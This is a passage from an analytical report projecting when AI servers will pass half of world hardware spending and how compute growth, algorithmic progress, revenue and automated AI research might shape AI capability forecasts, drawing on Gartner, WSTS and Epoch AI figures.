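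A better comparison uses the chips added for each developer during the year. In the rough estimate above, OpenAI gains 3.8 to 5.0 million H100e in 2026, which is 12% to 15% of the roughly 32 million that manufacturers sell. AI servers make up 31% of the world's hardware budget, so if OpenAI's chips cost as much per H100e as everyone else's, the machines added for it account for 3.6% to 4.8% of that budget. The same method gives about 2.4% for Anthropic.

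## From 2026 onward: when the share would pass half, and how far the date moves

If Gartner's forecasts for 2027 are right and spending keeps growing at the same pace, AI servers will pass half of the world's hardware budget in early 2028. A single developer would not pass half until late 2029, even if its spending tripled every year. Both dates are extrapolated from a starting share and two growth rates, and the growth rates may not last. Yearly totals are dated to the middle of the year, so a crossing 0.7 years after the 2027 total falls in early 2028.

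### AI servers against all other hardware

AI servers go from 31% of the hardware budget in 2026 to 42% in 2027. Spending on them grows 1.81-fold that year, while the budget grows 1.32-fold:

r = 1.81 / 1.32 = 1.37

t = ln(0.50 / 0.42) / ln(1.37) ≈ 0.55 years after 2027

The budget includes the AI servers themselves, so it is safer to compare them with all other hardware, which grows from $1,198 billion to $1,325 billion, or 1.105-fold:

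q = 1.814 / 1.105 = 1.64

t = ln(1,325 / 957) / ln(1.64) ≈ 0.66 years after 2027

The two results are about five weeks apart because the share is already close to half. AI servers would then make up 54% of the full-year 2028 budget. Buyers would have to spend about $1.74 trillion on them that year, slightly more than the world is spending on all hardware in 2026.

Even if growth slowed a good deal, the share would still pass half in 2028. In every row of the table except the top one, spending on other hardware is assumed to grow 5% a year after 2027. That is more than the 2% a year it averaged between 2018 and 2025, but less than the 11% in Gartner's forecast for 2027, which includes higher memory prices. In the top row, the 11% growth continues after 2027.

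| Yearly growth of AI server spending after 2027 | AI servers' share in 2028 | Years after 2027 | Share passes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% (other hardware 11%) | 54% | 0.7 | early 2028 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.9 | mid-2028 |
| 30% | 47% | 1.5 | around New Year 2029 |
| 20% | 45% | 2.4 | late 2029 |
| 10% | 43% | 7.0 | mid-2034 |
| 5% | 42% | never | never |
| –20% | 36% | never | never |

If growth in AI spending slows from 81% to 30%, the share passes half less than a year later, but slowing from 20% to 10% delays that date by four and a half years. The date depends on how much faster AI spending grows than other spending, and the difference is only five percentage points when AI spending grows 10% and other spending grows 5%.

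The "never" result holds only while those growth rates last. If spending on AI servers fell by a fifth in 2028 and then grew 30% a year, the share would pass half in spring 2031, a little over two years later than without the fall.

### Chip revenue

Gartner's figures for AI data centers, 36.5% of semiconductor revenue in 2026 and 53% in 2030, imply that the share grows by about 10% of itself each year:

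r = (53 / 36.5)^(1/4) = 1.098

t = ln(50 / 36.5) / ln(1.098) ≈ 3.4 years after 2026

Comparing AI with all other chip revenue gives 3.3 years. Both results fall in autumn 2029. The share for 2029 as a whole would be 49%, so 2030 would be the first full year above half.

Memory prices have little effect on the date. At 2025 memory prices, AI's share for 2026 would be about 41%, by the rough estimate made earlier from server costs. Starting from 41% and ending at the same 53% brings the date forward by only about three months. The timing of the increase between the two years is a bigger source of uncertainty. If most of the increase comes in 2027, when spending on AI servers nearly doubles, AI could pass half of chip revenue well before 2029.

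### OpenAI and Anthropic's share of AI compute

In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and pass half after 3.2 years, in early 2029. Comparing their compute with everyone else's instead of the world total moves the date to September 2029. If the companies' compute grows 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, while the world's still triples, they take 5.9 years to pass half.

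The rough estimates for 2026 also suggest a later date. The combined share rises from 18% to between 22% and 25% during the year. If the companies keep gaining on everyone else at that rate, their share would pass half between late 2029 and autumn 2032. The range is wide because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much capacity it will have at the end of 2026.

### One developer and the hardware budget

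OpenAI's planned compute spending is about 3% of the hardware budget in 2026. If the budget keeps growing 32% a year, as Gartner expects for 2027, the share grows by the developer's own growth factor divided by 1.32. For a developer whose spending triples:

t = ln(0.50 / 0.03) / ln(3 / 1.32) ≈ 3.4 years after 2026

| Developer's yearly spending growth | Years after 2026 | Share passes half | Its yearly spending by then |
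|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.4 | late 2029 | $2.2 trillion |
| 2-fold | 6.8 | spring 2033 | $5.7 trillion |
| 1.5-fold | 22 | 2048 | $390 trillion |

The last row is impossible, since $390 trillion is more than three times the world's present economic output. The hardware budget can't grow 32% a year for two decades. Most of its growth comes from AI, including spending by developers like this one.

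If everyone else's hardware spending instead grows 5% a year, the three results become 3.3, 5.4 and 9.7 years. This change hardly matters for a developer that triples its spending every year, but it shortens the slowest case by more than 12 years. But "everyone else" includes all the other AI companies, so this version assumes that their boom has ended while one company's continues. That company would still have to spend at least $2 trillion a year to pass half.

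The date is more sensitive to the growth rate when the starting share is small, because the share has further to grow. In the formula, the time to reach half is ln(0.5/s) divided by ln(r), so halving ln(r) doubles the time from any starting share. From 3%, the share has to grow nearly 17-fold, and slowing its growth from 2.27-fold to 1.52-fold a year moves the crossing from 3.4 years to 6.8. From 42%, it has to grow only 1.19-fold, and the same slowdown moves the crossing from two and a half months to five.

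Errors in the starting share move the date less. The machines added for OpenAI in 2026 may be worth up to 4.8% of the hardware budget rather than 3%. With yearly doubling, a share starting at 4.8% would pass half in 5.6 years instead of 6.8.

The hardware for a single training run would be worth half the budget even later, in late 2036. This projection starts from Grok 4, whose hardware cost about 0.8% of the 2025 budget. It assumes that the hardware cost of a run grows 1.9-fold a year, as that of leading AI supercomputers has, and that the budget grows 32% a year.

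### How far the forecasts have moved

Gartner's forecast for a single year can change by half within twelve months. In October 2025 it expected spending on data center systems to grow 19% in 2026, to $582 billion (Morgan 2025, *Gartner Raises 2025 IT Spending Forecast, Puts Out 2026 Prediction*). A year later IT-Online published a growth forecast of 74% for 2026. The intermediate figures come from IT-Online for April and from the Indian trade magazine Express Computer for February and July.

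| Forecast, billions of dollars | Earlier figures | Latest figure | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center systems in 2026 (Gartner) | 582 (October 2025), 653 (February), 788 (April), 822 (July) | 879 (October 2026) | 51% |
| AI servers in 2026 (Gartner) | 330 (September 2025), 428 (early 2026) | 528 (November 2026) | 60% |
| AI infrastructure in 2027 (Gartner) | 1,748 (January 2026), 1,890 (May) | 2,397 (November 2026) | 37% |
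| Chip revenue in 2026 (WSTS) | 1,511 (June 2026), 1,655 (August) | 1,803 (December 2026) | 19% |
| Chip revenue in 2027 (WSTS) | 1,914 (June 2026), about 2,140 (August) | 2,599 (December 2026) | 36% |

Over the same period, Gartner's forecast for devices in 2026 stayed between $836 billion and $868 billion. Nearly all of the revisions were therefore to the data center forecast, and they raised AI's share as well as the dollar amounts.

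The effect on the crossing date is large. IT-Online's *Global AI spending will surge to $1,5trn this year* (2025) lists September 2025 figures of $267.5 billion for AI servers in 2025 and $329.5 billion in 2026, a rise of only 23%. The table makes the comparison with all other hardware using Gartner's forecasts from three dates. The first row uses device figures from February 2026.

| Time of the forecast | AI servers' share in 2026 | Growth of AI servers | Growth of other hardware | Share passes half |
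|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 23% | 23% (2026) | 8% (2026) | mid-2035 |
| Early 2026 | 29% | 49% (2026) | 7% (2026) | early 2029 |
| Autumn 2026 | 31% | 81% (2027) | 11% (2027) | early 2028 |

The projected date for AI servers to pass half moved by more than seven years in about 14 months. The estimated share for 2026 rose by only eight percentage points, and most of the shift came from the change in the growth rate. A forecaster who did this calculation correctly in autumn 2025 would have had no reason to expect AI servers to pass half before the 2030s.

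Gartner's forecast for the year before had also been too low. In January 2025 it expected buyers to spend $202 billion on AI servers that year, according to the telecoms news site Mobile World Live, but they spent about $288 billion. Gartner's Lovelock also predicted that January that the largest cloud companies would operate $1 trillion worth of AI servers by 2028. If those companies and IT services companies buy 70% of all AI servers, together they will have bought $1 trillion worth by about the middle of 2027.

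Another revision of this size would bring the crossing forward to 2027. AI servers would make up half of that year's budget if spending on them exceeded Gartner's forecast by 38% and spending on other hardware stayed as forecast. Gartner has raised its 2026 figure by 60% since September 2025. But one upward revision doesn't make another likely, and all of these revisions come from the same boom, so they don't show how quickly Gartner would notice a downturn.

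WSTS has had just as much trouble forecasting chip sales. In December 2025 it published *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025), and its latest figure for 2026 is 80% above a trillion. Its estimate for 2027 rose by $685 billion between *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026), published in June, and the December 2026 forecast that Libnanews reported. Memory accounts for 69% of that increase. In August, *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026) recalculated the forecast with actual second-quarter sales. It gave $1,655 billion for 2026 and growth of 29% for the following year, which implies about $2,140 billion for 2027. That included only a third of the rise between the June and December forecasts.

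Long-range forecasts go out of date even faster. *AI supercycle could drive semiconductor market beyond US$2 trillion by 2030* (Huang, 2026) dates from July, and WSTS now expects the market to exceed $2 trillion by $600 billion in 2027. Gartner's 53% for 2030 dates from August, when it expected chip revenue of $1.9 trillion in 2027, so it may be out of date too. Much higher memory revenue could raise or lower AI's share, depending on who buys the memory.

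### Which assumptions move the date most

The next table shows how the date moves when one assumption changes at a time. In the starting case, spending after 2027 grows 30% a year on AI servers and 5% on other hardware, and the share passes half around the start of 2029.

| Assumption | Values tried | Share passes half |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of numerator | all data center systems / one developer whose spending doubles yearly | 2026 / 2033 |
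| Growth of AI server spending after 2027 | 50% / 10% / 5% | mid-2028 / mid-2034 / never |
| Memory prices | AI's share in 2027 is really 45% / 39% | mid-2028 / summer 2029 |
| Growth of other hardware | none / 10% | autumn 2028 / mid-2029 |
| Starting share | AI server spending in 2027 is 5% higher / lower | autumn 2028 / spring 2029 |

The date can move by years depending on which spending the numerator includes. Data center systems, including those not used for AI, already make up 51% of the hardware budget in 2026, so AI's share has already passed half if all data center spending counts as AI. A single company's share would not pass half until the 2030s. If dedicated AI clouds, the category in Wang's extrapolation, buy 70% of AI servers and the growth rates for 2027 hold, their share passes half in mid-2029, about a year and a half after the share of all AI servers does.

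The growth gap matters almost as much, and it is the only assumption in the table that can keep the share from ever passing half. The other three each move the date by about a year or less. The memory row shows how far the date moves if price increases distort AI's share by three percentage points in 2027, in either direction, which is about the same as the distortion estimated earlier for 2026.

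The order of the lower rows depends on how much faster AI spending grows than other hardware spending. If AI spending grows only 10% a year, the growth of other spending matters much more. The share then passes half in late 2030 if other spending stays flat, in mid-2034 if it grows 5% a year, and never if it also grows 10%. The range of dates from the memory correction also widens, to about five years.

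As in the 2018 calculation, the date depends mainly on the growth rate, which could move Wang's date by more than a decade, while the size of the budget had little effect. The starting share for AI as a whole is much better known in 2026 than it was in 2018, and much closer to half. Fast growth therefore leads to nearly the same date whatever else one assumes, though slow growth still leaves the date very uncertain.

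### What Gartner's long-range forecast implies

Gartner's forecast of investment through 2030 fits slow growth much better. AI providers will spend nearly $1 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion between 2027 and 2030, according to IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026). Spending that starts at $1 trillion and grows 17% a year reaches those totals:

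1.17 + 1.37 + 1.60 + 1.87 ≈ $6.0 trillion

*Gartner forecasts $4.9 trillion AI investment gap by 2030*, a UA.News article relaying a Fortune report, puts investment in 2030 at nearly $2 trillion, or more than 1% of world GDP, which agrees with the amount above for that year. It gives a total of $7.5 trillion for 2025 to 2030, which leaves about $500 billion for 2025 after subtracting the later years. Investment therefore doubles in 2026 and then grows by about a sixth each year.

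This is hard to reconcile with Gartner's November forecast that spending on AI servers alone will grow 81% in 2027, to $957 billion. If server spending stays at about 53% of all AI capital expenditure, as in 2026, with the rest going to buildings, networks and power equipment, total capital expenditure in 2027 would be about $1.8 trillion. That would leave only $4.2 trillion for the following three years, or $1.4 trillion a year, so investment would have to fall after 2027.

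The two forecasts don't cover exactly the same buyers, because companies and governments that aren't AI providers also buy AI servers. The October investment forecast may also have been too low by November. But if both are right, AI's share of the hardware budget peaks below half. If AI capital expenditure is $2 trillion in 2030 and servers are still 53% of it, AI servers would cost about $1.06 trillion. If spending on other hardware grows 5% a year from 2027, it would reach $1.53 trillion in 2030, and AI's share would be 41%, slightly less than in 2027. For AI's share to reach half, servers would have to make up 77% of AI capital expenditure.

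An earlier Gartner forecast implies a later crossing, but no peak. IT-Online's *AI spend grows 47%* (2026) reported that in May Gartner expected spending on AI servers to triple over five years. Tripling the latest 2026 figure gives about $1.58 trillion in 2031. If spending grows by the forecast 81% in 2027, about 41% of the increase would come that year, leaving growth of 13% a year after that. The share would then pass half in autumn 2031.

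Other firms expect much more investment. The Software Strategies Blog lists forecasts for 2030 of $3.8 trillion in AI-related capital expenditure from Citi, a bank, and more than $3 trillion in data center capital expenditure from Dell'Oro, a market research firm. Dell'Oro's figure includes data centers unrelated to AI. If Citi's figure has the same scope as Gartner's, and servers again make up 53% of it, AI servers would cost $2.0 trillion in 2030 and account for 57% of the hardware budget. Whether the share passes half by 2030 therefore depends largely on whether annual AI investment is closer to $2 trillion or $4 trillion by then.

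### Reasons for slower growth

Gartner bases its case for a slowdown on revenue. Data center owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their announced investment and financing costs and earn a 12% return. Gartner expects no more than $3.6 trillion of AI revenue to reach AI data centers, about 42% of what owners would need. More than $3.5 trillion of investment could then be at risk of impairment, which means owners would have to report that the assets are worth less than they paid.

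A low return doesn't stop spending at once. Gartner thinks the largest cloud companies could sustain their investment for years because they have large revenues from other businesses. It is more worried about neoclouds, cloud companies that specialize in AI chips, and predicts that over 80% of them will cease independent operations by 2030. When Gartner published this prediction in October, the unsecured bonds of the neocloud CoreWeave fell to distressed levels, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Tumble After Gartner Forecasts 80% Of Neocloud Market*. CoreWeave's chief executive called the market irrational and said the company's signed contracts would more than cover its debts.

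If some neoclouds failed, yearly hardware spending would fall more than the compute in use, because their machines would still work and whoever took them over would need to buy fewer new ones. AI's share of the hardware budget could fall for a year or two while the world's AI compute kept growing.

In an interview described in Asianet Newsable's *Gartner Warns $3.5 Trillion AI Investments In Jeopardy*, Lovelock went further, saying that compute capacity already exceeded demand and that AI companies were giving much of it away. That fits badly with Anthropic's purchases of short-term capacity at much higher prices in 2026, and with the prices SpaceX can charge. Asianet Newsable also reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 140% to 45%, which is better evidence of weakening demand. But 45% a quarter still compounds to more than fourfold a year, far above any growth rate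 for AI servers considered here.

Limited power could slow the growth of AI spending even if companies have enough money. Early in 2026, Gartner expected data centers' power consumption to double in four years, or grow 19% a year, according to Computer Weekly. The hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers has risen at nearly the same rate as their power needs, so spending on them can't grow faster than the power supply for long unless AI takes power from other uses. If spending on AI servers grew 19% a year after 2027, and spending on other hardware grew 5%, the share would pass half in early 2030. Gartner made its power forecast before most of the increases in its spending forecasts, so 19% may be too low.

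The effect of regulation is the hardest to quantify. Báo Mới's *Thị trường chip toàn cầu dự báo đạt quy mô gần 2.600* (2026), a Vietnamese report on the WSTS forecast, names two political risks. The Democrats' large victory in the US midterm elections of November 2026 made stricter rules for data centers more likely, and Dario Amodei has called for slower development of advanced AI. But many chipmakers have long-term contracts, mainly for GPUs and memory, which would keep some orders in place through a slowdown.

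A temporary restriction would delay the date much less than a permanent one. If new rules held AI server spending at its 2027 level throughout 2028, and growth of 30% a year then resumed, the share would pass half in spring 2030, about 15 months later than without the rules. Rules that permanently lowered growth from 30% to 10% a year would delay the date by five and a half years.

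## What happens to AI's growth when its share can no longer rise

The leading developers' compute has grown so fast partly because they keep taking a larger share of the world's hardware, and no share can rise forever. The compute bought for one developer in a year is the product of three quantities:

compute bought = share of the hardware budget × hardware budget × compute per dollar

Its growth factor is the product of their growth factors. Take a developer whose hardware spending triples in a year while the budget grows 1.32-fold, as Gartner expects for 2027. Its share then grows 3 ÷ 1.32, or 2.27-fold. If chips also deliver 30% more compute per dollar:

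2.27 × 1.32 × 1.30 ≈ 3.9

That is close to the fourfold yearly growth of OpenAI's compute. If the share stops rising, the first factor becomes 1 and growth drops to 1.7-fold a year. Purchases of compute then double every 15 months instead of every six.

The slowdown may come in steps, because a developer's share of the world's computing hardware can rise in two ways. The developer can acquire a larger part of the world's AI hardware, or AI hardware can become a larger part of all computing hardware.

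| Yearly growth factors | Developer's share of AI hardware | AI's share of the budget | Hardware budget | Compute per dollar | Compute bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both shares rise | 1.65 | 1.37 | 1.32 | 1.30 | 3.9 |
| Only AI's share of the budget rises | 1 | 1.37 | 1.32 | 1.30 | 2.4 |
| Neither share rises | 1 | 1 | 1.32 | 1.30 | 1.7 |
| Neither rises, and the budget grows 5% | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.4 |

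The last row is more realistic than the one above it. For AI's share to stay constant, spending on phones, PCs and ordinary servers would have to grow as fast as spending on AI, and this non-AI spending has never grown at close to 32% a year.

A developer's stock of compute would slow its growth only gradually, because the developer keeps the chips it already has. If growth in its purchases slowed from 3.9-fold to 1.7-fold a year, its stock would still grow 2.3-fold in the first year, 2.0-fold in the second and 1.8-fold in the third.

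### Fourfold growth without room to expand

In its May 2026 article on the developers' use of compute, Epoch AI applied this reasoning to OpenAI and Anthropic. As long as other users hold most of the world's AI chips, the two companies can increase their computing capacity faster than the world total grows by taking over capacity from those users. Once they hold most of the total, their capacity can grow only as fast as it does. Fourfold growth would then require AI capital expenditure to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thought this was feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

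Chip prices determine how far beyond doubling capex would have to go. If computing power per dollar improved at its historical rate of about 30% a year, capex would have to grow 4 ÷ 1.3, or 3.1-fold. But in 2025 the world's AI compute tripled while the largest cloud companies raised their capex by only 70%, as if each dollar had bought 76% more. At that rate, capex would have to grow 2.3-fold, which fits Epoch AI's wording better.

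The table compares both paths with world output, assuming that output is $120 trillion in 2027 and grows 5% a year in dollars. In the last column, capex keeps growing 70% a year. At the historical rate of chip improvement, this makes compute grow 2.2-fold a year.

| Year | World output | Fourfold compute, chips 30% better a year | Fourfold compute, chips 76% better a year | Capex up 70% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
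| 2027 | $120 trillion | $1 trillion (0.8%) | $1 trillion (0.8%) | $1 trillion (0.8%) |
| 2028 | $126 trillion | $3.1 trillion (2.4%) | $2.3 trillion (1.8%) | $1.7 trillion (1.3%) |
| 2029 | $132 trillion | $9.5 trillion (7%) | $5.1 trillion (4%) | $2.9 trillion (2.2%) |
| 2030 | $139 trillion | $29 trillion (21%) | $12 trillion (8%) | $4.9 trillion (3.5%) |
| 2031 | $146 trillion | $90 trillion (61%) | $26 trillion (18%) | $8.4 trillion (6%) |
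| 2032 | $153 trillion | impossible | $60 trillion (39%) | $14 trillion (9%) |

Fourfold growth could therefore continue for at most two or three years after AI's share can no longer rise. Epoch AI estimates that AI capex in 2026 already equals 3% of US GDP.

### Developers slow to the industry's pace

In 2025, Epoch AI researchers predicted a slowdown for a different reason. Their article on lead times estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time from planning a model to deploying it. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a large data center takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Longer lead times also delay funding, because investors want to see what the last round earned before they pay for one ten times larger. OpenAI had more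 than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have $1 trillion worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to about 2035.

So far OpenAI has sped up instead. Its planned compute spending for 2026 is three times the 2025 amount, well above the 2.2-fold trend. Lead times can also shrink, as xAI showed when it completed its first Colossus data center in 122 days.

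Plans for later years show better signs of a slowdown. OpenAI's forecast for 2027 implies slower growth in power capacity than before. Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies' capex could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. If the two figures cover the same companies, capex would grow about 60% in 2027, enough for roughly twice as much new compute as in 2026, but far less than four times as much.

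SpaceX is an exception. It plans to raise its investment from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report. That is roughly the 3.1-fold growth the whole industry would need, but a single company can grow that fast by buying chips that would otherwise go to other companies.

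### AI speeds up the economy

In Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE*, more compute lets AI automate more tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more compute. The model suggests that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world GDP and that growth could reach 2 to 20 times its usual 3% a year while automation proceeds.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) explains that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward by even a few years could justify such large sums. In the model's default run, the best level of investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, and the economy grows more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of all tasks.

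Skeptics of such growth usually argue that the tasks AI can't do hold back the rest. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years. Potlogea and Ho tested the objection by making tasks in their model harder to substitute for one another. They also added investors who doubt that full automation is possible, developers who capture only part of AI's benefits, and workers who can't change jobs. With all three additions, the modelled economy still grew 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

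The model is much less convincing about the present. Even when investors are uncertain and developers capture only part of the benefits, the best initial investment in the model is about 15% of world output, down from 24% in the default run. Actual investment in 2025 was a tiny fraction of either. Potlogea and Ho couldn't say which missing factor explained the difference, and they considered the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. *GATE* also assumes that software can replace people in every task, including those that would need robots. It shows how very high investment could pay for itself, but is weak evidence that investors will provide the money.

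Even 23% annual economic growth would hardly prolong the fourfold annual growth of compute. If chips improve 30% a year, capex reaches 10% of world output about 2.3 years after 2027 when output grows 5% a year, and about 2.7 years after when it grows 23%, a difference of only five months. For capex to stay at a constant share of output while compute quadruples every year, the world economy would have to triple every year. A boom could make it affordable to spend 10% of output on AI instead of 1%, but once spending reached that share, compute would again have to grow more slowly.

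### Revenue disappoints

The most detailed case for a fall in spending is Gartner's estimate that revenue will cover less than half of what data center owners need. Many investors seemed to share Gartner's doubts in late October 2026. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lost about $900 billion in market value in one day after reporting their third-quarter results.

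AI spending is straining the free cash flow of large technology companies, which is the money left after they pay for operations and investments. The combined figure for Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion to minus $45.2 billion in a year, Finance.ua reports. Bank of America expects about minus $163 billion for the largest cloud companies in 2027. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise $85 billion from investors, and Meta plans to raise $95 billion. The older businesses that used to pay for the data centers are also growing more slowly. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* describes how AI answers in Google's search engine have made search less profitable.

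But the same results show that Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year, Amazon's rose 39%, and Microsoft's Azure sales rose 48%. Google had more demand for its data centers than it could meet. Microsoft cut its capex guidance by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes this to other companies delivering capacity late. None of the four has announced that it will invest less because demand is weak.

Anthropic's accounts allow a more direct test, because they show what a frontier developer earns from the compute it pays for.

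| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 201% | 55% |
| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | $0.7 billion |

Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, from April to June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of that is a non-cash accounting charge that arose because Anthropic had become more valuable.

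These are strong results, but they depend on revenue growing faster than compute costs. If Anthropic's compute bill quadrupled every year and its revenue only tripled, the bill would exceed revenue again after about two years. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that revenue growth could decline, and some investors cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). One profitable developer can't justify the whole buildout either. Anthropic's compute bill for the half-year was about 3% of what the four large companies invested in the same months, though their investment will serve customers for years.

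A slowdown to the industry's pace needs the fewest special assumptions of the three outcomes. It happens if spending keeps growing at its recent rate. One of the other outcomes requires an unprecedented economic boom, and the other requires a reversal that hasn't shown up in the companies' spending plans.

### A constant budget still adds chips

Epoch AI saw no reason to expect AI progress to hit a "wall" in 2029 if compute growth slowed. A company whose spending stays flat still adds chips every year, and each year's chips are better.

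Suppose the world's AI compute has been tripling every year, so that two thirds of the stock is less than a year old. Spending then stops growing, while compute per dollar keeps improving 30% a year. Over the next year, buyers still add compute equal to 87% of the existing stock (0.67 × 1.3). Even if every chip is retired after four years, the world has 5.4 times as much compute four years later as at the start. If spending instead falls by half and stays there, the world has 2.7 times as much. The stock never shrinks in either case, but continued tripling would have made it 81 times as large.

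Developers can also give a larger part of their compute to final training runs, which used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and training budget in 2024. Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold for another year or two after total compute slowed. The extra training would leave less compute for the experiments developers use to find better algorithms.

### How much better algorithms can replace

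Algorithmic progress means getting the same result with less compute. The rates quoted earlier were 1.7-fold a year for image recognition and threefold for language models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

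The last estimate has a wide range because it is calculated by subtracting the effect of compute from the overall improvement. It also relies on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to measure that effect.

Algorithmic progress of 3.5-fold a year would soften a slowdown considerably. In the example at the start of the section, effective compute grows 3.9 × 3.5, or almost 14-fold, a year. If the developer's share stops rising and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, effective compute still grows 1.7 × 3.5, or about sixfold, a year.

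But better algorithms may depend on growing compute. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and an improvement that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically accompanied growth in compute. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute, effective compute in the example grows only 2.8-fold a year instead of sixfold, a difference far larger than those between most of the estimates above.

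### Consequences for capability forecasts

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what the pessimistic assumption implies. They used the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI agent completes half of the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. In their model:

growth of time horizon = k × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

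growth of algorithmic efficiency = m × growth of experimental compute

If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, the time horizon grows at k × (1 + m) × g. Here k is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises 1%, and m is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency rises when experimental compute rises 1%. The growth rates are continuous, so growing 3.9-fold a year means a rate of ln(3.9), or 1.36. Halving g halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

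Whitfill and colleagues estimate k at 0.454 and cite a value of about 0.95 for m at OpenAI. With these values, the time horizon doubles every seven months when compute grows 3.9-fold a year, in line with the historical record, and about every 17 months when compute grows 1.7-fold a year.

They also applied the model to OpenAI's internal spending forecast from 2025, in which growth slows after about 2028. Agents that can complete month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than on the old trend. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them must come after growth slows.

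The model's weak point is that compute and time horizons both grew steadily over the same years, so almost any constant relation between them fits. Within the Llama and Qwen families, larger models did have longer time horizons, roughly as predicted, but with some flattening among the largest models. If the flattening is real, delays would be longer, with week-long tasks slipping by seven years instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, as halving compute growth then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

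A more serious objection comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*. Time horizons grew much faster in 2024 and 2025 without any faster growth in compute, which suggests that capabilities depend on compute less than the model assumes. Reinforcement learning was part of the reason, but developers can't keep scaling it up so fast once it takes up a large part of training. The post itself forecast slower progress in 2026 and 2027. Another discovery of this kind could still make up for several years of slower compute growth, but it can't be predicted from trends in compute. Losing some doublings of compute would also make little difference if Garfinkel was right that each one achieves little.

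### AI systems as researchers

Whitfill and colleagues exclude the possibility that AI systems take over AI research and speed it up without additional chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think this could happen. Some of them are researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. If AI can do all of the research, better AI means more and faster researchers, who produce still better AI. Progress accelerates if this workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. They cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for the ratio of these two rates, where anything above 1 means acceleration. If the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the research, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

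AI researchers need chips to run on, though. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models total research capacity as capped at the human researchers plus the AI researchers that the available effective compute can run. A company with 5,000 human researchers and enough compute for the equivalent of 20,000 more has a limit of 25,000, however capable its AI is. A more capable model raises what the company could achieve with unlimited compute, but only more chips or more efficient software increase the number of AI researchers it can run.

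That limit may be too high. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches top researchers at today's running costs, one frontier developer's present compute could run the equivalent of millions of them. Compute for experiments is then more likely to be scarce than compute for running AI researchers. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggests that software improvements alone can't produce an explosion in AI progress. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and better methods might let them do so more often. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and ask companies to report how they divide their compute.

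Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how close AI research is to sustaining its own acceleration, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their calculation, each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to speed up without more compute or people. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, and that it is rising. If that is right, AI's help with research reduces the effect of a compute slowdown but doesn't yet fully offset it.
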